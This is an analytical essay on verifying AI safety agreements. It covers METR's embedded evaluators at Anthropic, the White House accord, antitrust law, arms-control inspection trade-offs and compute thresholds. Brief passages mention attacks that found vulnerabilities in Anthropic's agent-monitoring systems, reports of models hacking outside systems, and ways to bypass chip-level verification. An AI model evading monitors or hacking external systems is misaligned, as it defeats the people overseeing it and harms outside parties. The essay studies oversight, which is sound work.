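Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the evaluators and asked governments to require them of everyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

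Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. He thought the most feasible was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be hardest. Amodei argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." That may be true if both sides slow down, but a country that slows while its rival secretly doesn't could lose a great deal, so this agreement would need the strongest verification.

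His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

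He also announced steps Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. It was holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Rivals can see whether a company releases a model, but not when it starts a training run or what its researchers use internally. The delay and the 14-day wait would therefore reassure them more if someone outside Anthropic confirmed both.

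### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members, and Anthropic has no veto over publication. However, the company can require redactions and supplies the team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may disclose that Anthropic redacted material and whether a conclusion depended on it.

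Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators are meant to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who are expert in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

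METR's first publications after the announcement came on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An internal auditor might have raised the same doubt, but rivals and the public probably would not have heard about it.

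They learned of the doubt 113 days after the date it concerned. A lag of almost four months is within the limit in the earlier repeated game at a monthly discount factor of 0.9, but it requires a fair amount of trust. Evaluators can be much faster when they study current work instead of reviewing a company's report on past work. METR published its separate assessment of how AI affected Anthropic's research in October only days after the month ended.

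Access also reveals faults that documents may not show. Earlier in 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The six METR employees can cover only part of what Anthropic's monitoring flags, which is about 100,000 transcripts a week, or more than 16,000 per person. They can test whether the filters work and read samples, but they have to rely on Anthropic's own systems for most of what happens inside the company.

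### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company should set up four layers of control:

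1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the faults they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

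The accord had no dates at first. The companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on some in early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
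| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene the board's independent committee for a compliance review |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promises are also voluntary. The accord creates no new legal requirements and, as Gan noted, sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as leaving room for a tougher federal regime later.

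The accord's reporting line is as serious a weakness as its lack of penalties. The external auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's own board. That may help directors who want to know what their engineers are doing, and on the day of the signing the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But an auditor's report on OpenAI goes only to OpenAI's board, so Google's directors learn nothing from it.

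### Bills in Congress and a hotline with China

A law could give evaluators powers that a company can't withdraw. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

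Under a liability rule, a developer that cuts safety pays only if a harmful accident follows. Suppose cutting safety raises the chance of such an accident by 2 percentage points. In Table A, the expected penalty has to exceed 2 payoff points before a developer complies even when its rival does, so the damages would have to exceed 100 points, about 17 times what a developer earns when both comply. Few companies could pay that much, so the draft's evaluators and limits on speed would do more than its liability rule to change a developer's choice, if the regulator could also penalize developers for breaking the limits.

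There is much less between the United States and China. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps that the White House took during a Chinese state visit in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but neither government can use it to check a laboratory, and either can hide an incident by not reporting it.

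### Four tests

Four tests show how far each arrangement could restrain a race. A penalty for breaches is essential only in games like Table A.

| Arrangement | Do rivals learn the findings? | Soon? | Does a breach cost anything? | Who is covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Conclusions, with redactions | In weeks to months | Reputation only | One company |
| White House accord | Only if a company publishes them | No date for audits to end | No set penalty | Six US companies |
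| SAFE AI Act draft | Only if the government publishes them | Mostly after 18 months | Liability for harm, possible bans | Companies under US law |
| US–China hotline | Governments learn of reported incidents | Possibly within hours | No | Two governments |

None of the four passes every test. METR's work at Anthropic does best on informing rivals, and the bill does best on penalties. Combining them would help, for instance through a law that required every large developer to have embedded evaluators who publish a verdict on a fixed date. Such a law still wouldn't cover Chinese developers. If American companies think those developers are close behind and won't slow down, even a perfect domestic scheme may not keep the American companies from racing.

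### Should companies police themselves?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the comparison fails even if Amodei is sincere, because the government requires bank supervisors and backs that requirement with heavy fines. Without such a requirement, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of its client Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

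Karpf's most concrete objection is about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earns as much, the money will probably come from people invested in the company. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR understaffed and not truly independent, and thinks Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

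METR is a nonprofit, but AI companies have given it "access and tokens" to use their models for both research and evaluations. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the warning threshold, which is some evidence that the companies haven't captured it. But the disagreement did Anthropic little harm, because METR still judged the risk low. An evaluator's independence would face a harder test if it found a reason to stop a profitable release. Gyges's point that an evaluator's authority can be revoked would matter less if ending its access were itself a breach of the agreement and had to be announced to every rival.

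Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and he wants governments to make evaluators compulsory. Karpf's remaining disagreement with him is about who writes the rules, since a law requiring what Anthropic already does would burden its competitors more than Anthropic. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI needn't wait for one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the accord as the solution, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

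Amodei also argues that competition can reward safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If he is right, this increases the benefit of complying even when rivals cut safety investment. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice to fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. The mechanism also works only for practices that recruits can see and care about.

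Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different objection, which applies to both public and private monitors. She worries that people are discussing audits that the science can't yet support. Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Auditors can still check whether a company follows its rules, but when they certify that a system is safe, they are giving an opinion, and readers need the evidence to judge it.

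### Why competition law stands in the way

American companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning without considering any justification. These usually include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to develop and release fewer products.

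Felstead compares three ways to pause. If each developer decides for itself, even under public pressure, the legal risk is small, because Section 1 requires an agreement. But each developer then has to guess whether the others will stop, and in Table B it needs to be 75 percent sure that they will.

A formal joint agreement would remove much of that doubt, but it carries the greatest legal risk. A court might condemn it per se, and even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly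 on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, including class actions, suits by state attorneys general, and treble damages, which would let customers who lost $1 billion collect $3 billion.

Developers can each sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This arrangement is easier to defend legally than a joint agreement because no developer promises its rivals anything. But if one company's failed test obliges another to stop work, the contracts together still restrain output much as a joint agreement would.

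The developers could lower the risk by dropping that link. Each would contract with the auditor to check only its own practices and publish the verdict, and would then decide alone how to respond to the others' results. That could be enough in Table B but not in Table A, where developers need a penalty. A penalty that competitors agree to impose on one another looks very much like the way a cartel disciplines its members. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors, also prove that an agreement exists.

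### The Danish concrete case

Publishing information can by itself help competitors keep to a bargain. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to collect and publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Sellers had been giving customers confidential discounts, and the authority hoped that buyers who could compare prices would push them down. Albaek, Mollgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for those grades instead rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year.

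They concluded that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. Their preferred explanation is that publication softened competition. A seller that secretly offers a builder 10 percent off may win the order and keep its other prices high. Once its rivals can read about the discount, they match it, and the seller has cut its price for little gain. Each seller therefore has less reason to offer discounts. The firms did not need to meet or sign a contract for this to happen. The evidence comes from one industry in one small country, and the researchers inferred the cause by ruling out alternatives, but the mechanism is the one that the cartels described earlier lacked when they could not see one another's sales.

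Shared safety monitoring is meant to work the same way, with cuts to safety in place of cuts to prices. Higher concrete prices hurt builders, though, while more safety testing may protect people who never bought the product. A judge can't tell from the monitoring alone which kind of commitment the firms are keeping. A pacing agreement can also both improve safety and keep prices up, since developers that release fewer models may face less pressure to lower prices.

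The content of a monitor's reports therefore matters legally as well as strategically. Rivals could fix prices much more easily if they knew each company's release schedule and how much computing power it had set aside for customers, but learning that every developer had completed its agreed tests would help them little. The monitor can reduce this risk by leaving prices, customers and release dates out of its reports.

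### Proposed legal remedies

Felstead proposes several ways to make room for safety agreements without exempting AI companies from competition law.

- Congress could widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. It now excludes agreements that restrict output. An amendment could admit restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, through a process that is open, time-limited and subject to review.
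- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI dangers would protect warnings and incident reports, but probably not a joint pause.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and say how they would treat safety work. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new ones.
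- Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review, a statement of how it would apply the law to a particular plan.

New guidelines and business reviews could come soonest, because neither needs a vote in Congress. They may have some support inside the government. Andrew Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines when he was an FTC commissioner, and he is now a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the six companies. But guidance from federal agencies doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a company that relied on it could still be sued.

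Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. The White House accord imposes no legal duty, so it offers no comparable protection. Its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and their lawyers will have to watch what else they discuss at those meetings. A statutory duty would also replace the penalties that rivals can't agree to impose on one another without legal risk, although it would bind only companies within reach of American law.

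## The cost of monitoring to secrecy

A developer may refuse monitoring even where the law allows it, because inspectors would learn more than whether it complies. Its secrets fall into three groups, and a leak from each would harm different people.

- Methods, such as a way of training models with half the computing power. Rivals can copy a method once they know it. The developer that paid for the research loses its lead, and if rivals speed up as a result, the public loses time for safety work.
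- Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who has them can run the model without paying to train it, and can strip out its safeguards. The developer loses, and so does anyone the thief then uses the model against.
- Military and security information, such as which data centres serve an army and how someone could break into them. A state loses here, because an adversary can use the information to plan sabotage.

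Model weights are the easiest to protect during an inspection, since inspectors can test a model on the developer's own machines without copying it. Methods are harder to protect, because records of what a developer did often show how it did it.

### When no level of inspection works

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons when both sides would save money by doing so. They find the usual answer, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect it. But inspection also reveals other things to the rival.

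In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly invest in weapons, and a rival may respond by arming or attacking. The first state can allow inspections or leave the rival to rely on spies and satellites. For a deal to hold, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state is better off complying. But they must not learn so much that the rival would do better to break the deal and use the information in an arms race or a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

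In Table A, a developer gains 2 by cutting safety while its rival complies. Suppose the penalty for being caught is 5, and let "openness" be the chance that inspectors catch a cut. The expected penalty then deters the developer only if openness is at least 40 percent, the minimum for assurance.

Suppose that complete openness would expose secrets worth 5 to the rival, and that partial openness exposes a proportional share. If the rival openly left the agreement with what it had learned, both developers would race again, and the rival would get 3 plus the value of the exposed secrets. It gets 6 by staying, so it stays only while the exposed secrets are worth no more than 3. Openness therefore can't exceed 60 percent, the maximum for security.

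| Value to a rival of everything that complete openness exposes | Minimum for assurance | Maximum for security | Workable openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 7.5 | 40% | 40% | Exactly 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | None |

If the secrets are worth 10, inspections thorough enough to deter cheating expose too much for a deal to be possible. Doubling the penalty would make a deal possible again by lowering the minimum needed to deter cheating to 20 percent. An inspection method that exposes fewer secrets for the same chance of catching a safety cut would also work. In all the workable ranges, the expected penalty is between 2 and 3, so each developer still complies only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

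Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of any cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by signing. This result depends on their assumption that arming is a waste for the two states together, so it doesn't carry over to the low-danger case in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where a firm earns more by racing than by pacing permanently.

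Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their cases. By 1996, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But the same office guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed inspections of these sites. Senior American officials took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

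A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. An agreement that treats every refused inspection as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, should first limit inspections to what a developer can safely show. Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in all three settings they studied, which also include the interwar years and the Cold War. Because they chose those settings themselves, their study can't show how often the trade-off has blocked other agreements.

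### How the test applies to AI developers

The trade-off is more severe when inspectors must look more closely and when the places they inspect hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the fuel for nuclear bombs, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can check them without seeing much else. Building weapons from the material is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at many military bases, so inspectors would have to search them all.

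Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre without learning much about a developer's methods. To decide whether those chips were used for safety or capability work, they must read code and experiment notes, which contain the methods rivals would most like to copy. On secrecy grounds, an agreement on total computing power should therefore be easier to reach than one on safety investment, even though safety investment is what the agreement is meant to protect.

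The secrets at risk also depend on the rivals' nationality. Two American companies mainly risk losing methods to each other, since neither is likely to sabotage the other's data centre. The United States and China would risk all three kinds of secret.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with METR show how much access one developer has given an outside evaluator. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company, before and during the start of the embedded-evaluator programme. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and took no payment.

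METR saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training compute, headcount, AI use and staff surveys. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also saw when each model became available to most employees. Outsiders usually know only the release date, and some models are never released. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

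Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) summarised this as twice the pace of a year earlier. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and gradable results, so the finding may not hold for open-ended research.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
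|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative benchmark analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The benchmark estimates use Anthropic's capability index. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

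METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make comparisons with other companies' models misleading.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that with the best internal model's help they worked roughly 12 times as fast in October. METR considered the polls very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is right, models wouldn't necessarily improve 12 times faster, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an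 afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled how fast Anthropic was moving, but it would have let others judge for themselves. METR wrote, in a passage that Brinsa quotes, that readers must instead rely on its judgment "much more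 than would be ideal".

A British parliamentary committee has since asked to see the evidence, in a letter its chair, Liam Byrne, sent to Anthropic on November 27. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4, refusing to provide the full report but accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) answered the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that would read it in private.

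Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a method that doubles a developer's pace would be valuable to every rival. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell the difference. METR saw the material and could tell, but it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

### What a rival learns from the verdict

A rival that reads only METR's conclusions still learns that Anthropic has sped up, that more training compute doesn't explain the speedup, and that AI assistance probably does. It doesn't learn how Anthropic uses that assistance, so it has little to copy. The news alone may still push the rival to move faster.

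An evaluator can also correct a company's public account without publishing the company's data. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

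The published figures would be much less useful for checking compliance. If an agreement had limited developers to 1.5 times their earlier rate of progress, METR's overall estimate of 2 would suggest a breach, but the estimate of 1.4 would not. Rivals can't see the evidence that led METR to prefer the higher figure, so they could only decide whether to trust METR.

The trust rivals need in the evaluator can be calculated for a pass-or-fail verdict. Suppose a pass from a sound evaluator is as informative as the government's silence in the earlier example, where 80 percent of breaches came to light. A pass would then raise a rival's confidence that the developer is complying from 60 to 88 percent. But the developer may have misled or captured the evaluator, which would then pass it even if it had breached the agreement. In Table B, where the rival needs to be 75 percent confident, a pass is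 enough if the rival thinks the chance that the evaluator was misled or captured is below 37.5 percent. A verdict alone can therefore support an agreement among developers who broadly trust the evaluator, but more suspicious rivals will want evidence.

The evaluator's right to speak freely affects this trust. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic could redact the November assessment but could not control its conclusions, so a rival has more reason to believe that assessment.

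### Ways to reveal less

Several methods would let a monitor learn enough about compliance while exposing fewer secrets.

| Method | What stays hidden | Whom rivals must still trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | Everything except its conclusions | The intermediary's judgment, honesty and computer security | In use |
| Restricted rooms and devices | Anything inspectors can't take away or the device doesn't report | The people who build, install and guard them | Rooms are possible now, but most devices for AI need development |
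| Cryptographic proofs | Everything except the proved fact | The source of the underlying records, and sometimes the chipmaker | Possible for simple sums, far from ready for large training runs |
| Structured transparency | Different facts from different readers | The people who set and apply the disclosure rules | Rules are possible now, but depend on the other methods |

In principle, an intermediary could remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a developer complies. According to Coe and Vaynman, states may still refuse one because they doubt that it is impartial or fear that an adversary will infiltrate it, as the CIA reportedly did with the inspectors in Iraq.

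Competing AI companies have already shared an intermediary. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with some non-public information, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). That access also makes METR an attractive target, and an organisation that holds four companies' secrets needs to be at least as hard to break into as the companies are. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits, according to a METR security update (2026). In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

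A restricted room lets inspectors read sensitive records without taking copies, though they can still remember what they read. A device can avoid this by reporting only what the agreement requires. American and Soviet negotiators used this idea for the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory because they would expose its stealth technology and radar to Soviet spies. It later proposed intrusive inspections of a single production facility, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type but revealed no technical details of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman report that negotiators knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but thought the inspections were good enough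 to deter cheating.

For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest small trusted computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. These would take in data from a developer's chips, analyse it with agreed software, and output only the result. Each side would need to examine the equipment thoroughly, because a device that reads all the traffic between a rival's chips would be very useful for spying if someone tampered with it.

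Monitoring that uses cryptography can reveal even less. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million.

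A developer could publish a hash of its job records, then prove, without revealing any of the jobs, that capability research used less than 20 percent of the listed chip-hours. But the proof would cover only the arithmetic, so it would still be valid if an engineer had mislabelled a capability experiment as safety research and made the total wrong.

The chips themselves could provide more reliable records. In confidential computing, a protected part of the chip runs an agreed analysis out of the owner's sight and signs the result. Rivals then have to trust the chipmaker and the chip's defences. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes how a determined government might bypass these defences by physically extracting the chip's secret keys or changing its stored data with a laser.

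Structured transparency is a plan for combining these methods. The parties agree in advance who may learn which facts, how to confirm that the records are genuine, how to check the analysis, and who may change the rules. In Anthropic's case, the public could see METR's conclusions, rivals could see a verdict on compliance, and Parliament could see the full report in confidence. Each additional reader of the full report makes a leak more likely, so Anthropic might reasonably ask the committee to read it in a secure room.

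### Are cruder checks good enough?

AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors could already monitor an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. People who doubt that the two countries could reach one often argue that neither would accept inspections without privacy-preserving technology, which may take years to develop. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, called whole-lab inspection, each country would place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, examine hardware, and read messages, work logs, code and computing records, with AI agents helping them search. Companies already collect much of this information for their own use. To find hidden projects, governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips in declared data centres.

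Inspectors with this much access would have a good chance of catching a breach in any company they could enter. The main dispute is over what else they would learn. AI Frontiers argues that inspections would add little to what already leaks, because employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on company Slack, while governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which only the extra information from inspections matters, so showing a rival's inspectors a secret the rival already has does no further harm.

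But developers don't act as if their rivals already knew their secrets. Anthropic's refusal to give Parliament the unredacted report is hard to explain if the company thinks its rivals know what is in it. Inspectors might also learn how to damage a rival's systems. AI Frontiers itself suggests that countries could respond to a refused inspection by corrupting training data or attacking chips, and an inspector who had spent months inside a laboratory would know much better how to do either.

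AI Frontiers also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. This precedent shows that rivals can admit each other's inspectors, but it is weaker support for unlimited access. In the negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, the two sides agreed only after they gave up "anytime anywhere" inspections, which are the closest parallel to whole-lab inspection.

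Growing fear of the technology could still make crude checks acceptable. In the example above, no level of openness worked when the exposed secrets were worth 10. Suppose a serious accident convinces both developers that racing is worth only 1 to each, instead of 3. A rival would then stay in the agreement until it had learned secrets worth 5, so the most openness that security allows would rise from 30 to 50 percent, above the 40 percent needed for assurance. Tension between governments needn't prevent this. An analysis in War on the Rocks points out that arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods.

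Governments could begin with the records that reveal the least about methods, such as chip counts and electricity use, and have human inspectors investigate when the figures are inconsistent. Inspectors would need to see code and experiment notes only for disputed computing jobs, at least until trusted devices could analyse them without revealing them to anyone.

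## The cost of monitoring to freedom

A company that accepts inspectors can at least bargain over which trade secrets they see, but monitoring also affects others who never signed an agreement, such as researchers who want to publish, start-ups that want to train a model, employees whose work the inspectors read, and customers whose requests run on the inspected chips.

### Whose freedom

The companies lose some choice over what to build. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes one set of possible US rules. Each leading company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, most of which it would have to publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Another option would bar companies from using any model less than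 nine months old for AI research. Such rules are meant to limit the companies, but their customers would also wait longer for better models.

Employees and customers lose some privacy. The sample log in Dean and Larsen's proposal for computing records lists research jobs under staff user names and customers' requests under shortened access keys or account numbers, so an auditor could see which person or account ran each job. Devices that read the traffic between chips could expose more, including what people type to a chatbot. The AI Futures Project warns that careless use of these devices could harm users' privacy, though technical measures may reduce the problem.

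Academic researchers and small developers have little to fear from an agreement that covers only the largest computing projects. But it may be hard to keep the agreement that narrow.

### Why a computing threshold has to fall

An agreement might cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually misses the systems it was meant to cover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that monitoring must therefore expand over time or cover a lot of computing from the start. According to Kaplan, a threshold of 10²⁶ would already have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

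Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which is 216-fold (6 × 6 × 6) over three years. To keep catching equally capable systems, the threshold must fall over those three years from 10²⁶ to about 4.6 × 10²³ operations.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At that speed, a developer needs about 11,700 chips, worth $365 million, to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and few organisations have that many. Three years later, the same capability would take 54 chips, worth $1.7 million at the same prices.

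Many universities, hospitals, banks and start-ups could buy or rent 54 chips. A monitor would have to check that none of these organisations was training such a model, although almost all their work would be harmless.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues used three families of models to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power, and the estimates ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. They also assumed that the rate was the same at every scale of computing, because they had too little data to test whether it was.

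In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against that assumption. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as models grow, chiefly the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

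Part of the measured progress may therefore come from building bigger models with the same methods, which doesn't help a developer that stays small. If so, the threshold could fall more slowly than the sixfold rate implies. But Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, far below the scale of current models. They also did not test the effect of better data or later stages of training.

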